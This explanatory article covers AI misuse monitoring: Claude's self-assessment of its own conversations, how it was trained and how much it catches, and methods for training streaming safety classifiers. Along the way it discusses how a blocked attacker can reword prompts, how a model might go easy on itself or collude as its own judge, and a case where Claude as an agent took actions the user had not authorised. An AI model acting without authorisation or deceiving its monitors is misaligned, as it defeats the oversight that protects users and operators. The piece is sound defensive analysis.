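The method takes little compute because Claude can reuse results it has already computed. For each token it processes, a language model computes intermediate results that it will need for later tokens. The server stores these in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result), so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write its assessment. A separate classifier is a different model and can't use the cache, so it has to process the conversation from the beginning, often together with a long written policy.

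凤凰网 reports that an assessment averages about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation. Ten tokens is too short for a full assessment with a sentence of explanation, so for most conversations Claude presumably writes little more than that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23% to the computation, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

### How Anthropic trained the assessments

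A second account on the same site, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), explains the training in two stages. The teacher was a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had Anthropic's safety policies in its prompt and wrote example assessments for one rule after another. The conversations included real violations and harmless requests that resemble them. One pair contrasted a user who wanted to scan a hospital's internal network with a student studying how software flaws work.

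Many of the training conversations showed Claude complying with a harmful request, because Claude had to learn to report its own failures. Ordinary training on these conversations would also have taught Claude to comply. Anthropic prevented this by computing the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, only on the assessment at the end, so Claude read the harmful answers without being trained to write them.

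The second stage was reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own outputs and training rewards the better ones. The reward depended on six things: a valid format, the right verdict on whether there was a violation, the right category, the right subcategory, an accurate record of whether Claude had refused, and a priority score close to the teacher's.

Anthropic also checked whether Claude could recognise kinds of harm it had never practised on. The researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on them. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it ranged from 80% to more than 90%. This suggests that the training taught Claude how to report harm, and that much of its ability to recognise harm came from elsewhere.

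### How much it catches

Zhang and colleagues found that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier considered high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which is not always right. If it missed a harmful conversation that Claude flagged, the correct flag would count as a false positive. If both models missed one, the figures would not show it. Claude also learned its assessments from a stronger model with the policies in its prompt, so part of the agreement may come from having had a similar teacher. 凤凰网 lists the teacher's blind spots among the method's limits, since the student will probably share them.

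The results depended heavily on the size of the model. At the same false-positive rate of 1%, recall by size was as follows, according to 凤凰网:

| Model | Recall |
|---|---|
| Extra small | about 16% |
| Small | 44% |
| Medium | 53% |
| Large | 96% |

The forum post *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* makes the general argument that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers should use more powerful models for it. The table supports this view, at least for models that Anthropic trained on the task. It also suggests that self-assessment would be of little use to a company whose service runs on a small model. That company would do better with a separate, larger classifier, despite the cost. (The 96% and the 78% for Claude Fable 5 seem to come from different tests, and so are not directly comparable.)

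Anthropic had used the method since June. 凤凰网 reports that the assessments led the company to one API customer responsible for more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and that it reported the case to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September the flags led to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. More than half of the offending organisations identified by the method had set off none of Anthropic's other alarms in the previous month. About a third of the flags concerned behaviour that the existing rules did not cover.

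### Flagging and blocking

A monitor that runs silently can detect ransomware and still let the user receive it. Anthropic tested self-assessment on 24 tasks that broke its rules. Using it to block responses in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, or from about 19 tasks to 13. When the same method ran silently in the background, it flagged 21 of the 24 attempts.

The explanation in 凤凰网's accounts is that a blocked attacker learns which message caused the trouble. The attacker can then reword it and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor catches 90% of harmful attempts and that attempts are independent. If the monitor blocks the attempts it catches, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9^10). If it only records its flags, the attacker has a 99% chance of having been flagged after two attempts (1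 − 0.1^2), and each further attempt raises that chance.

Despite the 21 flags, the attackers received every answer. Flagging an answer after it is delivered may be acceptable for a scam that needs thousands of messages, because closing the account after the first hundred prevents most of the damage. It is a poor way to handle a request for a weapon design, where one good answer could be enough. Self-assessment therefore works best alongside classifiers that can stop the most dangerous answers before the user reads them, and Zhang and colleagues present it as one more layer of defence.

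Silent flags have other uses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes how staff who find harmful outputs can work with the training teams to change training rewards, or adjust the instructions given to models already in use. Zhang and colleagues used self-assessment results to improve their other classifiers.

### The model as its own judge

One worry is that the model is assessing its own conduct. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that small external classifiers may understand less, but they are isolated from whatever prompt persuaded the main model to cooperate. If a user has talked Claude into something, asking Claude to review it only works if Claude is no longer persuaded when it looks back.

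There are reasons to think it often does. Claude writes each answer in response to the latest message, which may be only a small step from the one before. The assessment covers the whole conversation, and Claude has been trained specifically on conversations where it had already given in. A model's behaviour and its judgement can also differ. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that what a model is willing to answer does not always match what it would judge to be harmful. This mismatch is usually a defect, but it is useful for self-assessment, as in the ransomware example, where Claude wrote the code and then gave itself the worst possible report.

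The published results may still be too favourable. Anthropic collected them when few users knew the assessments existed, so attackers had little reason to try to influence the assessments. Now that the company has described the method, some attackers will look for prompts that distort both the answer and the assessment. The 24 test tasks are too few to show how well the method would resist such prompts.

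A deceptive model would be a harder problem, because the judge would then have a motive to lie. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's researchers recognise that a model may be lenient towards its own work, and use the word "collusion" for the more serious possibility. The assessments have caught Claude, while working as an agent, taking actions the user had not authorised. That is encouraging, and fits with related research that trains models to confess to misconduct. But these successes are little evidence that the assessments would catch a model that was hiding its behaviour from the user, because it could hide it from the reviewers too.

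A separate classifier would be useful even if it were weaker than self-assessment, provided it made different mistakes. If self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations and an external classifier misses 20%, the two together would miss about 4% if their errors were independent, but could miss as many as 20% if they missed the same conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe, which reads the guarded model's internal activations, were less closely correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Drawing on the guarded model's own processing may therefore add something that another external classifier would not. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment and controls that the model's arguments cannot override.

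### What one conversation leaves out

Even the whole conversation may not make the user's purpose any clearer than the request did. A reviewer then needs facts from outside the text, such as who the customer is and what work they have permission to do. In self-assessment, an administrator can supply some of these facts by adding a note to the hidden instruction, for example that this customer is authorised to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. According to 凤凰网, Claude then passes work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else.

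The conversation also may not show whether the help is dangerous in practice. Oathout and colleagues recommend that security experts examine what a coding agent has built, because the danger depends on whether the software works.

Harm can also be spread across several conversations, none of which looks harmful by itself. In another part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues used 582 harmful goals, each divided into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests (median seven). Monitors that judged the agent's actions did well on these (AUC 0.95), but all the requests for a goal were in one transcript. If the user had started a new conversation for each request, a monitor that reads one conversation at a time would have had only a single harmless exchange to judge each time, with no information linking it to the others.

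An operator can connect completed responses by keeping records of them and grouping the records by account. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic does this every night with the flags from self-assessment and refers organisations with several high-risk flags in a day to its enforcement team.

Grouping also helps with false alarms, which are a serious problem at this scale. One critic quoted by 凤凰网 objected that a false-positive rate of 1% would still put many innocent users on file. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a service has a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A monitor with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct, and no team could read 10,770 conversations a day with much care.

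Now suppose reviewers look only at accounts with at least three flags in a day. A harmless user who has 20 conversations that day has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1% chance of three or more. A user with five harmful conversations among the 20 has at least a 93% chance of reaching three. The threshold removes most of the false alarms and misses few persistent offenders, but it also misses a person who makes one dangerous request and never comes back.

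The calculation assumes that false flags are independent, which is too optimistic. A toxicologist who gets one false flag will probably get more, since all of their questions are about poisons, and grouping their flags makes them look worse. A business that sends 100,000 harmless conversations a day through the API would also get about 1,000 false flags a day, so reviewers have to consider the share of conversations that Claude flags and how serious the flags are, as well as the number.

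Investigators can use the same records to follow an operation over months. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. Someone reading a single session from such a campaign might mistake it for an authorised security test.

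### Who keeps the records

None of this is possible if the operator deletes the conversations. Stored text can even let the operator find what a monitor missed at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged biological content for outside contractors. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message that people had sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

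Many businesses do not want an AI company to keep their conversations, and some had agreements requiring immediate deletion. Starting with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required that it keep data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough. But banks, hospitals and other regulated customers found the 30-day rule hard to accept.

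Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and of stolen employee logins. Any flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The system entered public beta in November 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

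Sending flags to the customer should help establish why a user made a request. A bank's security team can find out in a few minutes whether the employee who asked about breaking into a payment system was supposed to be testing it, and Anthropic usually can't. This works less well if the customer is the offender, like the API customer behind the 100,000 violations, because the people who receive the flags may be the ones responsible for the flagged activity. Anthropic does not say whether the system can connect activity across companies, which it would need to do to detect an operation that used logins stolen from several of them.

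## How classifiers are trained to judge unfinished responses

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and developers usually have one label per response, harmful or harmless. A streaming classifier scores the response after every token or sentence, so its developers must also decide what the right score is at each point before the response is complete.

People disagree about the exact token where harm begins, so asking them to mark it doesn't work well. For the timing test in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, annotators instead marked the earliest harmful sentence, and the team dropped responses on which the marks conflicted. This left 813 labelled responses, enough for a test, but training sets in this field run to tens of thousands of examples. Developers have therefore looked for ways to train classifiers with only whole-response labels, or to have other models produce finer ones.

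### Two responses with the same opening

The easiest approach is to copy the response's label to all of its prefixes. Suppose two responses to a question about bleach both begin, "Bleach is found in most homes, and it reacts with several other cleaning products." Response A then explains how to make a poisonous gas, while Response B explains which products to keep apart. Copying the labels gives the same opening a 1 (harmful) in A and a 0 (harmless) in B.

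Classifiers usually learn by minimising a loss called binary cross-entropy. For a label y and a score s between 0 and 1, it is

loss(y, s) = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

For the shared opening, the two responses together contribute −log s − log(1 − s) to the loss, which is smallest at s = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use a pair like this to explain the problem with copied labels, which is that training pushes the score to 0.5 throughout a harmless opening. A service with a threshold of 0.5 would cut off response B before its safety advice.

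A score of 0.5 is wrong as a description of the text so far but correct as a forecast of whether the response will turn out harmful, because half of the responses in this tiny training set that begin this way do. But the forecast holds only for the training set, where harmful responses are far more common than in ordinary traffic. If one response in a thousand with this opening turns harmful in real use, the forecast should be 0.001.

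An operator can correct for part of this by raising the threshold, but copied labels are also noisy. An opening that happens to appear in three harmful responses and no harmless ones gets a target of 1, however bland it is. Kavumba and colleagues object that copying labels marks words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in an unsafe response. For words that common, the errors average out over many examples, but longer openings may appear too rarely for that to happen.

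### Predicting the final label anyway

Sharma and colleagues nevertheless copied the final label to every prefix. They started from a written list, the "constitution" of their title, of permitted topics, such as the properties of household chemicals, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests on these topics, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out refusals, and they also translated, paraphrased or disguised the texts to add variety.

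Their output classifier is a language model with an extra layer, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state at each token into a score. Training minimises

L = λ · L_next + Σ_t loss(y, s_t)

where s_t is the score after token t and y is the label of the full response. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the classifier working as a language model while it learns its new task, and λ sets how much this counts.

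Because a decision to stop a response is final, the researchers also changed the training loss to use the highest score so far at each point. Suppose a harmless essay on the history of poisons gets scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at four points. The loss on these scores is 1.64, and most of it comes from the spike to 0.7. But a service with a threshold of 0.6 would have stopped the essay at the spike, so the lower scores afterwards would have made no difference. Using the highest score so far, the sequence becomes 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and the loss rises to 3.72, so training penalizes the spike much more heavily.

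The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token then gets any correction, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one version to the other:

s_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · (highest σ(z) so far)

Here z_t is the value head's raw output, called a logit, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

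The running maximum discourages false spikes, but it doesn't solve the problem of the shared opening. The opening is still labeled 1 in A and 0 in B, so the best score there is still 0.5. A classifier trained this way predicts how the response will end.

### Giving the most weight to the highest scores

A year later, the probes in Cunningham and colleagues' system also learned from labels for whole exchanges, with a loss that deals with the shared opening directly. A probe takes the guarded model's activations at token t, written ψ_t, and computes a logit with a single weighted sum:

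z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Training adjusts the weights W and the constant b. Something this simple is prone to spikes on single tokens, so the researchers average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token has a logit of 12 and the other fifteen have −4, the single token would score 0.99999 on its own, but the average logit is −3, which gives a score of about 0.05. Averaging adds a short lag. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero.

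The other change is to the loss, which gives different tokens different weights:

L = Σ_t w_t · loss(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_u exp(z̄_u / τ)

This way of turning numbers into weights that add up to 1 is called a softmax. A higher averaged logit gets a greater weight, and the constant τ (1 in the experiments) controls how steeply the weight rises.

Take a response with averaged logits of −4, −4, −4 and 4 at four points. The probe thinks the first three are harmless and the last is harmful. The loss is then:

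| | If the response is harmful | If the response is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.02 | 1.02 |
| Softmax weights | 0.02 | 4.01 |

With equal weights, training penalizes the probe heavily for scoring the opening of a harmful response as harmless, even if the opening is harmless. With softmax weights the penalty is almost zero, because the last point has 99.9% of the weight. In the bleach example, the probe can therefore score the opening low in both A and B, and raise its score only when the gas-making instructions appear in A. When the response is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the penalty for it is about four times as large with softmax weights as with equal weights.

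The loss never tells the probe which part of a harmful response is the harmful part. It mostly reinforces whichever tokens already score highest. If harmful responses in the training data often began with "Sure, here is" and harmless ones never did, the probe could learn to flag that phrase. Harmless examples with the same phrases and subjects are what prevent this, so the method saves on token labels but needs a well-chosen set of harmless responses. (Machine-learning researchers call the general problem multiple-instance learning: a label applies to a collection, and at least one unknown member is responsible for it.)

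In the researchers' tests, attackers succeeded most often against a probe with neither change and least often against one with both. The deployed probe uses a slightly different average, in which a token counts for less the older it is, because that average requires storing only one number. The researchers did not try training with it.

### Marking where harm begins

Developers can also produce the missing token labels automatically. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, learned from labels that its developers made in this way. For each response already labelled unsafe or controversial:

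1. Several language models continue the response from each token, producing complete texts called rollouts.
2. Another version of Qwen3Guard, built for complete texts, judges every rollout. A token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of its rollouts are unsafe or controversial.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, reads only the prefix and judges whether it is unsafe as it stands, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
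4. The first token that passes both tests is the onset. Every token before it counts as safe, and the onset and everything after it get the response's label.

The developers chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in a pilot. They added step 3 because some language models produce harmful text from almost any starting point, which would place the onset too early. The rollouts probably correct the larger model in turn, when it flags an alarming phrase that nearly always leads to harmless text.

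The classifier has two separate output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. One head judges the request and the other judges the response. Both predict a level of risk (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. The request is complete when the classifier reads it, so the request head learns only from its final token. The response head learns from every token, with the loss

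L_response = (1/T) Σ_t (L_risk,t + L_category,t)

where T is the length of the response. The category term counts only where the true level is controversial or unsafe, since safe text has no category of harm. Separate heads also let the two judgements follow different rules. An attempt to override the model's instructions is a category of harm in a request, for instance, but not in a response.

In use, the classifier flags a response only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, so a single such token can't stop an answer.

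Onset labels fix the problem for the shared opening, since the sentence about bleach would count as safe in both responses, but the same problem can arise later in a response. The answer in the previous section quotes paragraphs from a racist pamphlet and then rebuts them. Another answer could quote the same paragraphs and then applaud them. The first answer is harmless overall, so the search for an onset never runs on it and the whole quotation counts as safe. In the second, the onset may well fall inside the quotation, in which case the classifier is trained on identical text with opposite labels. Only an onset after the end of the quotation would avoid this conflict.

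### Labelling individual words

The streaming content monitor, the classifier in *From Judgment to Interference*, learned from labels on single words in FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 responses. A language model first split each response into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, the researchers then marked every noun, verb and adjective as harmful, but not words like "of" and "but". In "Find the victim's email address", this rule would mark "find", "victim", "email" and "address".

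The rule is crude because it can label a harmless word like "email" as harmful. This matters less in practice because the classifier also reads the request and everything before the word, and can learn that "email" is harmful in a guide to breaking into accounts. Copying a harmful response's label to all its sentences or words would mislabel most of them. Even in harmful responses to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words in the dataset had harmful labels.

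The researchers first tried two subtler methods. One marked words whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other had GPT-4o-mini delete words to make the response harmless, and marked the deleted words. The researchers checked the labels by hand and judged neither set reasonable. Classifiers trained on these labels also did worse, with an average F1 over the two classes of 89.9 and 92.8, compared with 97.9 for the classifier trained on labels from the part-of-speech rule.

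The paper gives too little attention to a filtering step. The researchers kept a harmless response only if the language model had labelled all of its sentences harmless, and a harmful one only if the model had labelled at least one sentence harmful. They kept 12,837 of 14,064 harmful responses (91%), but only 16,245 of 29,564 harmless ones (55%). If the filter accounts for the whole drop, the language model had labelled something harmful in almost half of the harmless responses. That is plausible, because it was instructed to mark "sensitive" sentences as well as harmful ones.

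The discarded responses were probably the difficult ones, such as a calm explanation of how a poison works. A classifier needs those examples to learn that an alarming subject is not enough to make a response harmful. The test set came from the same filtered data, so the paper's scores don't measure how well the classifier handles such responses.

The loss combines three terms:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_resp + β · L_logic

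L_tok compares the token scores with the word labels. L_resp trains a second scorer, which uses the classifier's internal state at the last token to score the whole response. Both scorers share an underlying language model, so training the second should help the first recognise where a response is heading. The second scorer is removed after training. The weights α and β balance the terms.

L_logic penalises disagreement between the two scorers. If h is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score, then

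L_logic = −log(1 − h + h · m)

When the whole response looks harmful (h = 0.9) but no token does (m = 0.2), the logic term is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the term drops to 0.05. When the response looks harmless (h = 0.1) but a token looks harmful (m = 0.9), the term is only 0.01. It therefore pushes the classifier to give at least one token a high score in harmful responses, but does little to prevent false alarms in harmless ones, which is left to L_tok. The experiments are consistent with this interpretation. Without the logic term, recall on harmful responses fell by about five or six points at all three model sizes, while precision fell at only one.

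The service counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the response at the kth. The researchers used k = 4 for the main results. These four tokens can be anywhere in the response, whereas Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two in a row. Because the count never resets, a long harmless answer has more chances to reach four by mistake.

### Judging at the ends of sentences

SentGuard, the sentence-by-sentence classifier that Yu and colleagues built, needs no token labels. It is a language model that outputs a verdict as text ("safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe"), followed by a few words of structured evidence. "Uncertain" is for prefixes that show signs of risk but contain too little evidence for a confident judgement, and the operator can decide whether to stop the response or keep monitoring it.

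The training set, StreamSafe, has about 61,500 examples drawn from 8,900 conversations. The examples include full responses and prefixes cut from them. For each unsafe response, annotations identify the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence, and a fixed rule uses that position to pick the prefixes. If the fifth sentence of a twelve-sentence response is the first unsafe one, the rule takes the first four sentences and a random shorter prefix as safe examples. It takes the prefixes ending at sentences five, six and seven, plus the full response, as unsafe examples. From a safe response, it takes one early prefix and the full text, both labelled safe.

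Concentrating on the sentences around the onset gives the classifier pairs of texts that differ by one sentence and have opposite labels. This is the distinction it will have to make in use. Training starts with complete conversations, then mixes in the prefixes:

L = L_full + λ · L_sent

L_full is the loss on complete conversations, and L_sent is the loss on prefixes. Both are ordinary next-token losses on the written verdict and evidence. Setting λ = 4 gives the prefixes more weight. On the public test set WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete conversations caught 61% of unsafe responses within two sentences. Adding prefixes to the training data raised this to 89%.

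A "sentence" here is often only a clause. The software splits text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, which produces chunks of about ten tokens on average. It also splits at the dots in decimals and web addresses, so it would cut "1.5 litres" in two. It drops any text after the last of these marks and treats computer code like any other text. These flaws matter little for ordinary prose, since the researchers split responses the same way for training and testing. They may matter more for a coding assistant, where a harmful script could run for many lines without a useful place to stop.

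### Forecasting with sampled continuations

The methods that mark an onset train the classifier to recognise harm that is already there. Kavumba and colleagues train theirs, StreamGuard, to predict harm that has yet to appear. For a request x and a prefix of t tokens, they sample M continuations, have a judge score each completed response from 0 to 1, and take the average:

v_t = (1/M) Σ_m J(x, prefix + continuation m)

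J is the judge's score. If the researchers sample four continuations and the judge gives three of them a 1 and the other a 0, then v_t = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The loss for that prefix is −0.75 log s − 0.25 log(1 − s), where s is the classifier's output. This loss is smallest at s = 0.75, so the classifier learns to output the forecast v_t. At the last token the response is complete, so the target is the response's label.

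The main experiments used 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models (two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen2.5). The judge was the complete-text version of Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, which counts controversial text as unsafe.

Copying the final label to a prefix estimates the prefix's risk from a single continuation, the one that the model happened to write. StreamGuard's method is similar, but it averages the results of several sampled continuations. If the true risk at some prefix is 0.75, one continuation gives a target of either 0 or 1, with a typical error of 0.43. Four continuations reduce the typical error to 0.22, and sixteen to 0.11. With unlimited training data, the two methods would lead to the same scores, as long as the sampled continuations resembled the responses in the dataset. Averaging makes each training example more informative but requires generating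 a lot of extra text.

Generating sixteen continuations at every token of a 200-token response would produce 3,200 continuations for one training example. The researchers could skip most tokens because neighbouring prefixes have similar forecasts. A classifier trained with targets at roughly every eighth token did about as well as the standard one, and would need only about 400 continuations for the same response.

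The targets are attached to stretches of text rather than token numbers, so developers can reuse them for classifiers that divide text into tokens differently. Kavumba and colleagues made their targets using Llama's tokens, then used them to train classifiers based on Google's Gemma and on Qwen.

### An innocent opening that often leads to harm

Suppose a user asks for a story about a chemist and an apprentice, and the response begins, "The old man unlocked the storeroom and told the boy to watch closely." Nothing in this sentence is harmful. Suppose also that three-quarters of the responses that start this way go on to include working instructions for a poison. The methods would give the opening these targets:

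| Source of the method | Target for the opening |
|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 1 in three-quarters of the examples and 0 in the rest, so the best score is 0.75 |
| Kavumba and colleagues | About 0.75 in every example |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Safe |
| *From Judgment to Interference* | Harmless, if the labelling model judges the sentence harmless |
| Yu and colleagues | Safe, or possibly uncertain |
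| Cunningham and colleagues | The label of the whole exchange, but a low score costs almost nothing if a later one is high |

Qwen3Guard-Stream's labeling method would mark the sentence "safe" because only 75% of the rollouts are harmful, below the 85% threshold. Even if 95% were harmful, the larger model would read the sentence without the rollouts and find nothing wrong with it.

Given 100 such responses and a threshold of 0.5, a perfect forecasting classifier stops all 100 at the opening. This prevents 75 harmful stories before the user reads any instructions, but also cuts off 25 harmless ones. A perfect detecting classifier lets all 100 continue and stops the 75 harmful stories once the instructions begin, by which time the user may have seen the first few words of them. The 25 harmless stories arrive complete. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.8, the forecasting classifier also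 lets the responses continue until there is more evidence, though it may still act before the first instruction.

Forecasting therefore makes most sense for the most dangerous subjects, and detection for milder harms such as crude language.

The two kinds of target need not be far apart. Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the highest or the lowest of the continuation scores in place of the average. With the highest, a single harmful continuation is enough for a target near 1. With the lowest, every continuation has to be harmful, which is a stricter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream's 85% rule. They measured how often each classifier flagged an unsafe response by the end of its first unsafe sentence, and how often it flagged harmless responses with alarming vocabulary:

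| Target | Unsafe responses flagged in time | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 95.1% | 6.8% |
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.5% |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 4.1% |

Using the average score instead of the lowest caught far more harm in time and added few false alarms. Switching from the average to the highest caught less additional harm and added more false alarms than the first change did.

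One weakness of forecasting is that what comes next depends on which model is writing. Detection avoids this problem because instructions for a poison that are already in a paragraph are there whichever model wrote it. Suppose the guarded model turns the chemist's story into a recipe only 5% of the time. A classifier trained on continuations from less careful models would still give the opening a score of 0.75. An operator could sample continuations from the guarded model itself, but would then have to make new targets whenever the model changed.

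In Kavumba and colleagues' experiments, the choice of models affected how many unsafe responses the classifier flagged in time. It flagged 93.8% when all the continuations came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B. This is probably because Qwen2.5 more often continued a doubtful prefix safely, which lowered the targets. The researchers warn against models that refuse too readily for this reason, and they used a mixture of four so that no single model's habits would dominate.

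### The models behind the labels

All these methods rely on other models for at least some of their training data. In the Qwen3Guard project, several Qwen models voted on the labels for complete responses, and those labels trained the complete-text classifier. That classifier judged the rollouts that determined the onsets for Qwen3Guard-Stream and the continuations for StreamGuard. A mistake in the original votes can therefore affect two streaming classifiers from different organisations. The votes matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 above 0.9 on a validation set, but some of the remaining errors are probably systematic.

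Sampling more continuations does not remove the judge's errors. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful continuations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. For a prefix with a true risk of 0.75, the average target will be 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 0.69, however many continuations the developers sample. A small bias like this hardly matters, because the operator can lower the threshold. A judge that consistently fails to recognise one kind of harm is a more serious problem, because the targets for that kind will be close to zero and the classifier will learn to let it through.

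The labels also reflect one idea of what counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy covers copyright violation and some false statements about governments, as well as violence and self-harm. StreamSafe uses the same eight categories for responses, in almost the same words. Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and SentGuard all learned much the same policy, so their good results are weaker evidence than three independent successes would be. An operator with different rules would have to relabel the data.

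Cunningham and colleagues compared training their probe on probabilities from a larger classifier with training it on the yes-or-no labels from their synthetic data, and found little difference. This suggests that the probe did not rely heavily on the larger classifier's judgement, although models had also produced the synthetic data.

The datasets also contain few or no harmful responses to harmless prompts. Of the 12,837 harmful responses in FineHarm, only 160 followed a harmless prompt. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts because no safe prompt in their datasets had an unsafe response. Classifiers built from such data are trained on almost no examples of an ordinary question whose answer drifts into a synthesis route, or of a model that misbehaves unprompted. They may learn to treat a harmless request as a sign of a harmless response, and give less weight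 to the response's text when the request gives no warning.

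## How early and how accurately streaming classifiers detect harm

A streaming classifier can stop a harmless response because its opening looks harmful without the text that follows, or it can detect harm only after the user has read it. Researchers can measure the first kind of mistake with F1 scores and false-positive rates, and compare these with the scores of classifiers that run on the whole response. To measure the second kind, they need a test set in which people have marked where the harm starts.

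### What streaming costs in F1

Qwen3Guard makes a good comparison because its developers built one version for complete texts and another for streaming on the same family of language models. Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with both versions on six public sets of labelled English responses. In the streaming tests, StreamGuard and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both follow Qwen3Guard's rule of two flagged tokens in a row. The table gives F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter versions and, in the last column, for HaloGuard 2.0, a 0.8-billion-parameter streaming classifier that Lenin and colleagues released in November 2026.

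| Benchmark | Qwen3Guard, complete text | Qwen3Guard, streaming | StreamGuard | HaloGuard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 96.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 70.5 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 81.7 |
| BeaverTails | 86.6 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| XSTest | 92.1 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.9 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 71.9 |
| Average | 83.6 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 83.6 |

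Streaming lowers Qwen3Guard's score by about three points on average, and StreamGuard recovers roughly half of that. Qwen3Guard loses less than one point on BeaverTails but almost five on XSTest, where most of the responses are safe answers to questions that only sound dangerous. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that streaming classifiers cut off sensitive but harmless responses and do worse against jailbreaks, and attributes both weaknesses to the missing future text. The XSTest result is consistent with the first weakness.

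Missing text can't fully explain the three-point gap, because by the last token the streaming version has read everything the complete-text version has. One other difference is that the streaming version can't take back an early flag. The two versions also produce their judgments differently. The complete-text version reads a written policy and then writes a verdict, while the streaming version uses a small output layer to produce a score at every token. That difference in design probably accounts for some of the gap. On a seventh test set, made from the output of reasoning models, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version scored slightly higher than its complete-text counterpart (85.4 to 84.0).

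HaloGuard 2.0 appears to close the gap with a tenth of the parameters. Lenin and colleagues chose its two thresholds on the benchmarks, so they also tried choosing them on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half, which gave 83.3. This small correction doesn't account for a bigger problem, which is that they built part of the training data by studying an earlier version's errors on the same six benchmarks. They kept the test examples out of the training data, but the classifier still got extra training on the kinds of mistake these benchmarks test for.

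The average also depends heavily on SafeRLHF. Without it, HaloGuard 2.0 averages 84.0, StreamGuard 84.4 and the complete-text Qwen3Guard 86.2. HaloGuard 2.0 is weakest on WildGuardTest, where it missed 30% of the harmful responses.

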